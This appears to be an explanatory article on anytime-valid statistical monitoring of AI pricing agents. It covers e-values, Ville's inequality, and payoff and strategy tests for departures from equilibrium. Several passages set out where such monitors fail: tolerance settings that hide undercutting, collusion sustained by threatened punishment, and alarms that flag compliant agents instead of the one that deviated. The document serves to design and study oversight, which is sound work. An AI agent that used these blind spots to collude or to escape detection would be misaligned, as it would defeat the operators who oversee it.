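# Anytime-valid monitoring of AI agents for departure from an agreed equilibrium

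## Repeated games, equilibrium and tests that can be checked at any time

Anytime-valid monitoring is a statistical method for testing a hypothesis while the data are still coming in. The observer can check the evidence after every new observation and stop at any time, and the probability of a false alarm still remains below a limit chosen in advance. Companies that run online experiments and researchers who pool medical studies already use the method. It has been applied more recently to games, where the observations are the moves of agents that play each other repeatedly and the hypothesis is that they are still playing as expected.

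Two online sellers of the same product might each let an AI agent set their prices. Every morning, each agent posts a price for the day without first seeing the other's. The marketplace operator expects a certain pattern of prices, either because the sellers agreed on it or because past play had settled into it. The operator sees the prices each day and wants to know whether the pattern still holds. A yearly audit could reveal a change months too late, and the marketplace has no last day on which to run a final test.

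### A price game and its equilibria

In game theory, one morning's pricing is a *stage game*, defined by the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. A repeated game is the same stage game played round after round. Suppose each seller can post a high or a low price, with profits scaled between 0 and 1. The first number in each cell is Seller 1's profit.

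| | Seller 2 high | Seller 2 low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 high** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| **Seller 1 low** | 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

A low price takes customers from a high-priced rival, but two low prices wipe out both profits.

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over actions, such as "high with probability 2/3, low with probability 1/3". An *equilibrium* is a way of playing from which no single player gains in expectation by changing its own action. In a *Nash equilibrium* the players also randomise independently of one another. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the condition as

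E[uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every alternative action a′ᵢ,

where uᵢ is player i's payoff, aᵢ its action and a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else.

The price game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one seller prices high and the other low. The low-priced seller's payoff would drop from 0.7 to 0.6 if it raised its price, and the high-priced seller's would drop from 0.2 to 0 if it cut its price. In the third, each seller prices high with probability 2/3. A high price then earns 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.2 on average, and a low price earns 2/3 × 0.7. Both equal about 0.467, so neither seller has a reason to change.

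In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players can act on a shared source of chance. For example, an intermediary might pick one of the three combinations high–high, high–low and low–high with equal probability and tell each seller only its own price. A seller told "high" knows that its rival is equally likely to price high or low, so it earns 0.4 on average by obeying and 0.35 by pricing low. A seller told "low" knows that its rival prices high, so it earns 0.7 by obeying and 0.6 by pricing high. Both sellers therefore follow the advice, and each averages 0.5.

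A *coarse correlated equilibrium* requires only that no player would do better by ignoring the advice and playing one fixed action in every round. With two prices this is equivalent to correlated equilibrium, because "always low" differs from the advice only in rounds when the advice was "high". With three prices the two concepts can differ. Suppose Seller 1 also has a clearance price, which earns it 0.6 against a high-priced rival and nothing against a low-priced one, and which affects the rival exactly as a low price does. Suppose too that the intermediary replaces half of Seller 1's "low" messages with "clearance". Seller 1 now averages 0.483 by following the advice, and no fixed price would earn it more than 0.467, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because when Seller 1 hears "clearance" it knows that its rival is pricing high and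 that a low price would earn it 0.1 more.

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. The weaker concepts matter for software agents because they are linked to learning. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done by playing some other way. Gauthier and colleagues recall that if every agent's average regret, compared with always playing any one fixed action, shrinks to zero, the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

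Both sellers setting a high price is not an equilibrium of the stage game under any of these definitions, because either seller gains 0.1 by undercutting the other. When the game is repeated, the sellers can still keep prices high if each expects a price cut to start a price war. A monitor that uses the stage game as its benchmark counts these high prices as a departure, which suits an operator worried about collusion.

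Gauthier and colleagues assume that in every round the agents' joint action comes from one fixed distribution, independently of earlier rounds. That is a strong assumption for agents that learn, and much of what follows depends on it.

### Why rechecking an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test fixes the sample size in advance. For example, an operator might collect 100 days of prices and then compute a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if the *null hypothesis* is true. Here, the null hypothesis is that the agents play as expected, and the operator rejects it if the p-value is under 5%. The 5% error rate holds only if the operator tests once, on day 100. If the operator tests every week and raises the alarm at the first p-value under 5%, the chance of a false alarm rises above 5%.

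Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how the false positive rate rises when a 5% test is repeated at equal intervals as patients accumulate in a trial of two equally good treatments.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

The last row follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how far random sums stray from their expected value. A running total of chance deviations, divided by its standard error, will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. The statistician Francis Anscombe called collecting data until this happens "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

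The calculation goes back to *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), by Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe, which also covered coin tosses. *Weekend at Bernoulli’s*, a 2014 blog post by Statistics in Seattle, re-created the coin table with 10,000 simulated runs per entry. In those runs, a 5% test repeated after every toss rejected a fair coin about 17% of the time by toss 50 and 26% by toss 150.

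One remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold at each look. Pocock's thresholds of 1.58% for five looks and 1.06% for ten bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. This requires fixing the number of looks in advance, which a marketplace operator cannot do. Gauthier and colleagues compare rerunning a fixed-sample equilibrium test on a growing record to "sequential p-hacking".

### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

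The alternative is to measure evidence by the money a gambler wins in a game that is fair, or unfavourable to the gambler, when the null hypothesis is true. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) presents the theory this way, and each of the theory's technical terms corresponds to something in the game.

A *filtration* is the growing record of what the gambler knows at the end of each round. The gambler must choose each bet using only that record, before the next outcome appears. A *stopping time* is a rule for when to quit that also uses only that record. "Stop after 30 days" and "stop after three low prices in a row" are stopping times. "Stop the day before the price war" is not, because following it requires knowing the future.

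An *e-value* is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is the payoff of a ticket that costs one dollar and, under the null hypothesis, returns no more than a dollar on average. A gambler who starts with one dollar and puts everything into a new ticket each round holds the product of the payoffs so far. Provided that each ticket is fairly priced given the past, this running wealth W₀ = 1, W₁, W₂, … is a *test supermartingale*: it is never negative, and under the null hypothesis

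E[Wₜ | record up to round t − 1] ≤ Wₜ₋₁.

If the two sides are always equal, the wealth is a test martingale.

By the optional stopping theorem, the gambler's expected wealth in such a game is at most 1 at every stopping time, however they choose when to quit. An *e-process* is any nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value obeys the same bound. Every test supermartingale is therefore an e-process, but some e-processes are not test supermartingales. The difference matters when the null hypothesis contains many distributions, because an e-process can then be the lowest wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each distribution. Ramdas and colleagues note that for some very broad null hypotheses, useful e-processes exist even though no test supermartingale can ever grow.

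Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) warn in *E-values as statistical evidence* that a list of e-values is not automatically an e-process. Suppose each toss of a fair coin produces a separate e-value, 2 for heads and 0 for tails. Each e-value has expected value 1, but someone who keeps tossing until the first head is certain to report a 2. Multiplying the e-values together prevents this, because the product stays at zero after any tail.

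### Ville's inequality and a coin worked by hand

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler in such a game rarely gets rich. For a test supermartingale and any α between 0 and 1, under the null hypothesis,

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

A monitor that raises the alarm when wealth first reaches 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long it runs.

The proof follows a gambler who walks away at the first crossing. Write b for 1/α and T for the first round in which wealth reaches b. Let Sₙ be the money of a gambler who bets as before until round T and then keeps the winnings untouched. Before each round the gambler knows whether T has already passed. If it has not, the next bet brings no expected gain; if it has, the money does not change. So the expected value of Sₙ never exceeds the starting dollar. On every path where the wealth has reached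 b within n rounds, Sₙ is at least b, and on all other paths it is at least 0. Hence

1 ≥ E[Sₙ] ≥ b × P(T ≤ n),

and P(T ≤ n) ≤ 1/b = α. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever crossing.

Suppose one seller has agreed to toss a fair coin every morning and to price high on heads and low on tails. The operator suspects that the seller prices high too often, so each day it bets a fixed share λ of its current wealth, the *betting fraction*, on heads. Its wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ after heads and by 1 − λ after tails. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the wealth is a test martingale.

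With λ = 0.5, heads multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.5. If the coin lands heads, heads, tails and then heads every time, the wealth after each toss is 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70, 8.54, 12.81, 19.22, 28.83. The alarm comes on toss 11, after ten heads and one tail. If the coin alternated between heads and tails instead, each pair of tosses would multiply the wealth by 0.75, and it would shrink toward zero.

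With λ = 1 the wealth doubles on heads and falls to zero on tails, so it reaches 20 only if the first five tosses are all heads. The false-alarm probability is therefore 1/32, or about 3.1%. This is less than the permitted 5% because the wealth jumps from 16 to 32 and overshoots the threshold. But after one tail there is no money left to bet, so no later run of heads can raise an alarm.

de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the whole gap between the bound and the true rate. Over any N rounds,

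1 = b × P(T ≤ N) + V + D + R,

where V is the expected overshoot at the crossing, D is the money the gambler expects to lose to unfair odds before crossing, and R is the expected wealth on paths still below the threshold. In the all-or-nothing game the equation reads 1 = 0.625 + 0.375 + 0 + 0 once N is at least 5. They also computed the rates for milder bets against a fair coin with the alarm at 20. With λ = 0.8 the chance of a false alarm within 50 tosses is 3.5%, and with λ = 0.2 the chance within 150 tosses is about 3.0%. These bets look only for an excess of heads, whereas the significance test in the blog simulation looked in both directions, so the comparison with its 17% and 26% is not exact. Still, an operator who suspects either direction can split the starting dollar between a gambler on heads and a gambler on tails, and the 5% limit holds for their combined wealth.

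An operator who commits to a final round can use the slack. For λ = 0.2 and a last look at toss 150, de la Peña and colleagues lower the threshold from 20 to 13.15 and keep the false-alarm probability just under 5%. That guarantee does not hold beyond toss 150, so the lower threshold is a poor choice for a monitor with no planned end.

### What the guarantee covers

The limit α is the maximum probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true throughout. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) defines a valid sequential test by this condition, which must hold for every distribution in the null hypothesis. Other monitors control only the *average run length*, the expected number of rounds until a false alarm, and their designers accept that one will eventually occur.

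α is not the probability that a given alarm is false. Suppose an operator watches 1,000 pairs of sellers, of which 990 comply and 10 have drifted, and runs each monitor at 5%. The compliant pairs can produce about 50 alarms over the life of the system, and the drifted pairs at most 10. Five alarms in six could then be false with every monitor working as specified. The share depends on how common departures are, which the operator has to learn from somewhere else.

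α also does not limit the time to detection. A gambler who never bets keeps one dollar forever, which satisfies Ville's inequality but never detects a departure. Chugg and colleagues point out that low wealth therefore does not prove compliance, because the bets may have been too small or aimed at the wrong departure.

Detection speed depends on how fast the logarithm of wealth grows when the null hypothesis is false. For small α, the expected time to an alarm is, to leading order, log(1/α) divided by the expected growth of log-wealth per round (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026, *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*). For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the best fixed fraction of wealth to bet is 0.8, and the formula gives about 8 tosses at α = 5%. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the best fraction is 0.2, and the formula gives about 149 tosses. This is consistent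 with the exact calculation by de la Peña and colleagues, in which a monitor with the ideal bet catches the 60% coin within 150 tosses only 64% of the time.

Staking the wrong fraction can do far worse than delay detection. An operator who stakes 80% per toss on the 60% coin goes broke despite picking the right side. The typical multiplier is about 0.75 per toss, because each tail loses four fifths of the money. The false-alarm limit still holds, but the test loses most of its power to detect anything. Clerico and colleagues add that even a test certain to reject eventually may reject too late to be useful, and they design bets around deadlines instead of long-run growth.

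### From Ville to e-values

Ville introduced the test martingale to study what it means for a sequence to be random. He showed that an event has probability zero exactly when there is a betting strategy whose wealth grows to infinity whenever the event happens. Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s with tests that track a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. That ratio is a test martingale, and *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) describes Wald's method as implicitly based on martingale techniques he had to derive himself. Wald's tests had a stopping rule fixed beforehand. In the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins and his colleagues dropped that requirement and built tests that could run indefinitely. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Robbins's motives as the closest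 to those of the present field. The rule of betting for the fastest growth of log-wealth came from John Kelly's 1956 work.

For decades, few statisticians worked on these ideas. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory on betting games in books published in 2001 and 2019. Interest rose sharply from about 2017, when several groups, including Peter Grünwald's and Aaditya Ramdas's, found general ways to bet against a null hypothesis made up of many distributions. The hypothesis that two agents are playing some equilibrium is of this kind. The price game alone has three Nash equilibria and infinitely many correlated ones, and an operator who sees only prices and profits may not know which one the agents are supposed to be playing.

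## Testing equilibrium from payoffs alone

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) designed a test for an operator who knows the payoff of every action but not which equilibrium the agents are playing. The operator uses the agents' actions and the payoff table to work out whether some other action would have given an agent a higher payoff. The test appears in *Betting on Equilibrium*, the January preprint of *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*.

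### From a missed profit to a bet

After each round, the operator takes a player i and an alternative action a′ and computes the *payoff increment*

X = uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ),

which is what the player earned minus what a′ would have earned against the same opponents' actions. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so X lies between −1 and 1, and a negative X means that the player missed a profit. In the price game, suppose Seller 1 prices high and the alternative is a low price. Then X is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 if the rival also prices high, and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 if the rival prices low. If Seller 1 already prices low, X is 0.

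A gambler who doubts the equilibrium stakes a fraction λ of current wealth, between 0 and 1, on X being negative. The round multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 − λX, which cannot fall below zero. In equilibrium no alternative action earns more on average, so E[X] ≥ 0 and

E[1 − λX] = 1 − λE[X] ≤ 1.

The one-round bet is therefore an e-value. For example, when each seller prices high with probability 2/3, the average increment for "low" is 2/3 × (2/3 × (−0.1) + 1/3 × 0.2) = 0, so the bet is fair.

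The gambler's wealth after t rounds is the product of the t multipliers. It is a test supermartingale if E[X] ≥ 0 also holds given the past. Gauthier and colleagues derive this conditional inequality from their assumption that rounds are independent. The proof also works under a weaker condition, the *round-by-round null*, that in every round no alternative action has a higher expected payoff given the past. This condition allows agents to change their strategies between rounds as long as they are in equilibrium in each round, but agents that are still learning may not meet it.

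The operator runs one such process for every action of every player, which makes four in the price game. With m processes, the monitor raises an alarm when any of them reaches m/α. If the null hypothesis is true, each process has a probability of at most α/m of ever reaching this threshold, by Ville's inequality. These probabilities add up to at most α, so the probability of a false alarm is also at most α. For the price game at α = 5%, the threshold is 4/0.05 = 80.

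The inequality E[X] ≥ 0 holds in every equilibrium, so the operator does not need to specify one. But the operator must know the payoffs of actions that nobody took, and errors in those payoffs can invalidate the guarantee.

### How much to bet

Suppose an alternative action would earn a player η more per round on average, so that E[X] = −η. Gauthier and colleagues show that λ = η maximizes the guaranteed growth rate of the gambler's log-wealth across all distributions of X with this mean.

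The curve log(1 − λx) is concave, so it lies above the straight line that joins its values at x = −1 and x = 1. Among all distributions with mean −η, the one with the lowest expected log-wealth therefore puts all its probability on those two endpoints. This worst case is a biased coin: the gambler wins with probability (1 + η)/2 and loses with probability (1 − η)/2. The expected growth per round is

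g(λ) = (1 + η)/2 × log(1 + λ) + (1 − η)/2 × log(1 − λ),

where log is the natural logarithm. Its derivative is zero when (1 + η)(1 − λ) = (1 − η)(1 + λ), which simplifies to λ = η. The 60% coin, with its best fraction of 0.2, is the case η = 0.2.

An operator rarely knows η in advance. The solution, which goes back to Herbert Robbins, is to divide the starting dollar among many values of λ and add up the results. Each portion is a test supermartingale, so the total is one too. If the operator spreads the dollar evenly over all λ between 0 and 1, the expected number of rounds until a process with gain η reaches a threshold b is at most

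12 (log b + log(4/η) + log(3/2)) / η².

The proof uses only the money bet at fractions between η/4 and η/2, which is η/4 of the starting dollar. That money must grow by a factor of 4b/η to reach b on its own. Its average log-growth is at least η²/12 per round, and the final bet can overshoot the target by a factor of at most 3/2. Dividing the required log-growth, including the overshoot, by the log-growth per round gives the bound. If the operator knows η, betting the smaller of η and 1/4 lowers the bound to 9(log b + log(1 + η))/η².

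Both bounds grow without limit as η shrinks, and some such growth is unavoidable. Even if a player misses a gain of exactly η in every round, a gambler with a fixed λ needs log b / log(1 + λη) rounds. Gauthier and colleagues therefore promise detection only for gains of at least some positive η.

### A worked example

Gauthier and colleagues illustrate the test with a two-player game in which both players prefer to match each other's action.

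| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| **Player 1: B** | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 |

Suppose Player 1 plays A with probability 0.8 and Player 2 plays A with probability 10/11. Player 2 plays A so often that Player 1 would do better to play A every time. The increment for this alternative has three possible values.

| What happens | Probability | X |
|---|---|---|
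| Player 1 plays A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays B, Player 2 plays A | 2/11 | 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 |
| Player 1 plays B, Player 2 plays B | 0.2/11 | 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5 |

The average is −0.1, so η = 0.1. With λ = 0.4, a missed profit multiplies wealth by 1.24, a round in which B was the right choice multiplies it by 0.8, and the other 80% of rounds leave it unchanged. The expected log-growth is 2/11 × log 1.24 + 0.2/11 × log 0.8, or about 0.035 per round. The game has four actions, so the threshold at α = 5% is 80, and log 80 is about 4.38. Dividing 4.38 by 0.035 gives about 125 rounds.

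The same calculation for other bets gives very different times, all of them far below the proved bounds.

| Setting, with η = 0.1 and threshold 80 | Rounds to an alarm |
|---|---|
| Proved bound, even spread over λ | at most 10,200 |
| Proved bound, η known | at most 4,000 |
| Worst-case coin, λ = 0.1 | about 875 |
| This game, λ = 0.1 | about 450 |
| This game, λ = 0.4 | about 125 |
| This game, even spread over λ | about 80 |
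| This game, λ = 1 | about 60 |

Part of the gap comes from the proof, which uses a growth rate of η²/12 per round. Even for the worst-case coin, the best bet grows at about η²/2 per round, six times as fast. The two extra logarithms also nearly double the growth that the proof requires. Together, the slower rate and the extra logarithms account for the factor of about twelve between 875 and 10,200.

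The rest comes from the game, in which X is usually 0 and the gambler wins ten out of eleven of the other rounds. In the worst case, X is −1 or +1 in every round and the gambler wins only 55% of the bets, so the bets must be small. The average of X² is 0.07 in this game, compared with 1 in the worst case. Because the risk of loss is so low, larger bets make the gambler's money grow faster. Gauthier and colleagues calculate that the growth-maximising fraction is 5/3, which is above their limit of λ = 1.

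That limit protects against an increment of +1, but an operator who knows the payoff table can see in advance that the increment for "always A" never exceeds 0.5 in this game. Any λ up to 2 would keep this process nonnegative, and the expected multiplier at equilibrium would still be at most 1. With λ = 5/3, the alarm would come after about 47 rounds. The bound of 10,200 is a poor forecast for any particular game, and an operator can get a much better one by putting the actual payoffs and a suspected departure into the growth formula.

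The even spread over λ works well here because large bets do best. It works less well for very small gains, because the best bet is then close to zero, where the even spread puts little of the starting dollar. Orabona (2026), in *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs*, worked out how the spread affects the expected time to an alarm. If β is the best bet, an even spread adds about log(1/β) to the log-growth required, while a spread suitably concentrated near zero adds only about log log(1/β). For β = 0.001, these amounts are about 6.9 and 1.9. Orabona proves that no valid test can improve on the smaller amount across the whole range of small departures. As both α and the departure shrink, an even spread can need arbitrarily many times more observations than the concentrated one.

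### Comparison with a fixed-sample test

Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, designed a test for a fixed number of rounds. The operator records k independent rounds, treats each player's observed frequencies as that player's strategy, and checks whether those strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The test must accept if no player can gain more than δ by deviating, and reject if some player can gain more than δ + ε. It may give either answer when the largest possible gain falls between these thresholds, because no finite sample can separate an equilibrium from strategies arbitrarily close to it.

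With n players and m actions each, both kinds of error have probability at most α if

k > 72/ε² × (log(m + 1) + log n + log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 24).

For the worked game with ε = 0.1 and α = 5%, this gives about 74,000 rounds, against 10,200 for the betting test. Both figures are worst-case guarantees with loose constants, so they do not show that betting is seven times faster. Babichenko and colleagues also give a test for correlated equilibrium that needs only about 4,100 rounds in the same game. Their guarantees limit the probability of missing a departure by a fixed date, while the betting bound limits only the average time to detection.

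The earlier test, by Babichenko and colleagues, assumes that the tester sees only the players' actions, not their strategies, although Gauthier and colleagues write that it requires knowledge of the joint strategy. So the advantage of the betting test is that the operator can check the result after every round and does not have to choose k.

Some operators have a deadline, such as the end of a contract, and for them a test that is valid forever can be needlessly cautious. In *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026) keep the betting test but adjust the bets to the time remaining. They show that a gambler who is far behind schedule can improve the chance of reaching the threshold by betting more than the growth-maximising fraction, and that one who is ahead can do better by betting less. Ville's inequality holds for any bet the gambler fixes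 before the round, so Taga and colleagues could train a neural network to choose the bets without weakening the false-alarm limit.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

The payoff test is based on the inequality that defines coarse correlated equilibrium. It does not check that players randomise independently, which a Nash equilibrium also requires. Two sellers who follow an intermediary's advice can therefore pass the test without playing a Nash equilibrium. In the price game, none of the four processes tends to grow while both sellers follow the intermediary's advice.

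Correlated equilibrium also rules out gains from changing only some of one's actions. To test for it, Gauthier and colleagues let the gambler see the player's action before betting. The operator can then run a separate process for each switch of the form "play a′ whenever you would have played a", betting only in rounds when the player plays a.

In the clearance-price example, Seller 1 hears "clearance" in one round out of six and could earn 0.1 more in that round by posting a low price. The process for "always low" does not grow, because a low price loses money on average in the rounds when the advice is "high". With λ = 1, the process for "low instead of clearance" grows by 10% each time Seller 1 posts the clearance price. Seller 1 has six possible switches and Seller 2 has two, so the threshold is 8/0.05 = 160. The alarm comes after Seller 1 has posted the clearance price 54 times, which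 takes about 320 rounds.

According to Gauthier and colleagues, the detection time for correlated equilibrium grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. This holds when a player could gain a fixed amount from a single switch, but not for every departure. Babichenko and colleagues proved that in two-player games with m actions each, any test needs at least √(m/2) rounds to distinguish an exact correlated equilibrium from play in which some player could gain 1/2, even if the test is allowed a 25% chance of error. With 20,000 actions each, the minimum is 100 rounds.

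Their proof uses matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player also announces a label that has no effect on payoffs. In the equilibrium, both players always announce the same random label and the coins are random. In the departure, each label always comes with the same pair of coins, so the loser could win by playing the other side of the coin whenever that label came up. The two cases look identical until some label appears twice. The total gain from switching sides is large, but it is spread over thousands of labels, with very little gained on each. In the formula of Gauthier and colleagues, η shrinks as the number of labels grows, so the detection time rises.

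### Watching many deviations at once

The threshold m/α rises with the number of actions, so waiting for one process to reach it can be slow when there is moderate evidence for each of several deviations. As an alternative, Gauthier and colleagues propose e-BH, which adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. It lists the deviations that appear profitable and limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of listed deviations that are not actually profitable, counted as zero when the list is empty.

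The operator sorts the m wealths from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th wealth is at least m/(kα), and puts the top k deviations on the list. With four processes and α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm if one process has a wealth of at least 80, two have at least 40, three have at least about 27, or all four have at least 20. This alarm never comes later than one that requires a single process to reach 80.

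A wrong entry on a list of k has wealth of at least m/(kα), so its share of the list, 1/k, is at most α/m times its wealth. Its expected wealth when the monitor stops is at most 1, so it adds at most α/m to the false discovery rate. There are at most m such entries, so together they add at most α. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, give two conditions for this argument to work with data that arrive over time. The operator must read all the wealths at one common stopping time, and every process must be valid given the information from all of them together.

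The January preprint violated the common-time requirement. Its procedure listed every process that had ever reached the required level, even if that process's wealth had since fallen. But a process's highest wealth to date is not an e-value, since a gambler who could always cash in at the peak would profit from a fair game. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide, 2025) gives a counterexample with two true null hypotheses. Both processes start at 0 with probability 1 − 2α and at 1/(2α) otherwise. In each round, there are three equally likely outcomes, in which both processes halve, the first doubles while the second halves, or the second doubles while the first halves. In a million simulated runs, e-BH applied to the highest values had a false discovery rate of about 1.08α. Gauthier and colleagues credit reviewers with finding the mistake, and their corrected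 proof uses the current wealths at the time of the first alarm.

If an operator keeps watching after an alarm, deviations can drop off the list as their wealth falls, and the correction's guarantee does not cover a list compiled from several dates. Tavyrikov and colleagues restore the guarantee by shrinking each process's highest wealth M, for example to √M − 1. With this formula, two processes that would have needed to reach 40 each must reach 1,681 instead. With only four processes, the single threshold of 80 is better because it already allows the operator to use past peaks.

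The requirement of shared information matters to a marketplace that watches many pairs of sellers because, as Wang and colleagues point out, data from one stream can reveal the future of another. If a seller in one market copies yesterday's price from a second market, an operator who watches both can predict the copied price and stop just before it appears. A process that is valid on the first market's data alone then loses its guarantee. This problem does not occur within a single repeated game, because all the processes use the same record of joint play.

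An operator who only wants to know whether the equilibrium still holds can average the wealths of all m processes and raise the alarm when the average reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. The average is itself a test supermartingale, so the false-alarm probability remains at most 5%. This alarm comes no later than the e-BH alarm, because whenever e-BH lists k deviations, their wealths add up to at least m/α, which makes the average at least 1/α. The main use of e-BH is to identify which deviations are profitable.

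### Tolerating small gains

Agents that compute their strategies approximately will rarely be in exact equilibrium, and a monitor that runs forever will eventually detect even a trivial gain from deviating. Gauthier and colleagues let the operator set a *tolerance* ε, the largest gain that the monitor ignores. The operator adds ε to every payoff increment X and uses the betting factor 1 − λ(X + ε). If no deviation gains more than ε, the average of X + ε is at least 0 and the test remains valid.

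The shift also requires smaller bets, a condition that Gauthier and colleagues do not mention. Because X + ε can be as large as 1 + ε, λ must be at most 1/(1 + ε) to keep wealth from going negative. With ε = 0.25, λ can be at most 0.8. At λ = 1, an increment of +1 would multiply wealth by −0.25, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

Tolerance also slows the detection of larger gains. In the worked game, a tolerance of 0.05 changes the average increment from −0.1 to −0.05, and the gambler loses a little in the 80% of rounds that used to be neutral. At λ = 0.4, the expected wait rises from about 125 rounds to about 280. In the price game, a tolerance of 0.1 would prevent the monitor from detecting two sellers who always price high, because a seller gains exactly 0.1 by undercutting.

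### Agreements that rely on future punishment

The null hypothesis of the payoff test is that the agents are playing an equilibrium of the stage game. Each increment compares payoffs within one round and excludes any effect a deviation would have had on later rounds.

Suppose both sellers always price high and earn 0.6 a day. Each has announced that after any price cut it will switch permanently to the mixed equilibrium, which earns each of them about 0.467 a day. A seller who undercuts earns 0.7 once and 0.467 a day from then on. If a seller values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's, keeping the agreement is worth 0.6/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 0.7 + 0.467δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good whenever δ is at least 3/7, so high prices are an equilibrium of the repeated game for sellers with any ordinary degree of patience.

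The payoff test flags these sellers with certainty. The increment for "low" is −0.1 every day, so with λ = 1 the wealth grows by 10% a day and passes 80 on day 46. With an even spread over λ, it passes 80 on day 65. The null hypothesis is false from the first day, so this is not a false alarm in the statistical sense. But if the sellers had agreed to cooperate and the operator wanted to check that they still were, the monitor would flag them for cooperating. It would raise no alarm if the agreement collapsed and both sellers went back to the mixed equilibrium.

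Using equilibrium of the repeated game as the null hypothesis instead is difficult. Gauthier and colleagues describe checking the equilibrium conditions as computationally intractable in games where players care about future rewards, because the check requires knowing all the play that would have followed each deviation. In the price game, the operator would have to know how a seller would have responded to a price cut that never happened. The record of prices and profits does not show that response if the threat of it deterred the cut.

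### Who triggers the alarm

An alarm in one player's process shows only that this player could have earned more. It does not establish that this player departed from the equilibrium, because the reason may be that another player changed strategy.

Suppose the two sellers are at the mixed equilibrium, each pricing high with probability 2/3, and Seller 2 starts pricing high every day while Seller 1 keeps to the original mix. On each day that Seller 1 prices high, it would now have earned 0.1 more by pricing low. At λ = 1, its process for "low" therefore grows by 10% on two days out of three and reaches 80 after about 69 days. Seller 2's processes have no tendency to grow, because Seller 1's mix still makes both prices equally profitable for Seller 2. The monitor therefore flags Seller 1, which complied, rather than Seller 2, which departed from the equilibrium.

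The same thing can happen whenever an equilibrium involves mixing, because a player who mixes is indifferent among the actions it uses. Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated game of rock-paper-scissors with 20 players. Five players favoured rock, but the alarms mainly flagged the other fifteen, who could have gained by playing paper. To find out which player changed, an operator needs to know what each one was supposed to do.

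## Testing whether agents follow an agreed strategy

An operator who knows the strategy each agent agreed to play can test the agents one at a time, without knowing their payoffs. After every round, the operator divides the probability of an agent's action under a suspected alternative strategy by its probability under the agreed strategy. The product of these ratios is the wealth of a gambler who bets that the agent has switched to the alternative. Gauthier and colleagues developed this strategy test for repeated games and for games whose conditions change from round to round.

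### The likelihood ratio as a bet

Let π(a) be the probability of action a under the agreed strategy and q(a) its probability under the alternative. When the agent plays a, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor q(a)/π(a). A compliant agent plays a with probability π(a), so the expected factor is

Σ π(a) × q(a)/π(a) = Σ q(a) = 1,

where the sums run over all actions. The bet is fair, and the wealth is a test martingale. With n agents, the operator raises the alarm when any agent's process reaches n/α, and Ville's inequality keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α. The argument requires a compliant agent to draw every action from π, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

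Suppose a seller has agreed to price high with probability 50% each day, and the operator suspects the true probability is 70%. A high price multiplies the wealth by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a low price multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This is the same as betting against a fair coin with λ = 0.4.

Unlike the payoff test, the strategy test can identify the agent that changed. When Seller 2 switched from the agreed mixed equilibrium strategy, pricing high with probability 2/3, to pricing high every day, the payoff test flagged Seller 1. A strategy test with "always high" as the alternative multiplies the wealth in Seller 2's process by 1/(2/3) = 1.5 a day, so the wealth passes the threshold of 2/0.05 = 40 on day 10. Because Seller 1 still plays its agreed mix, its process has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40.

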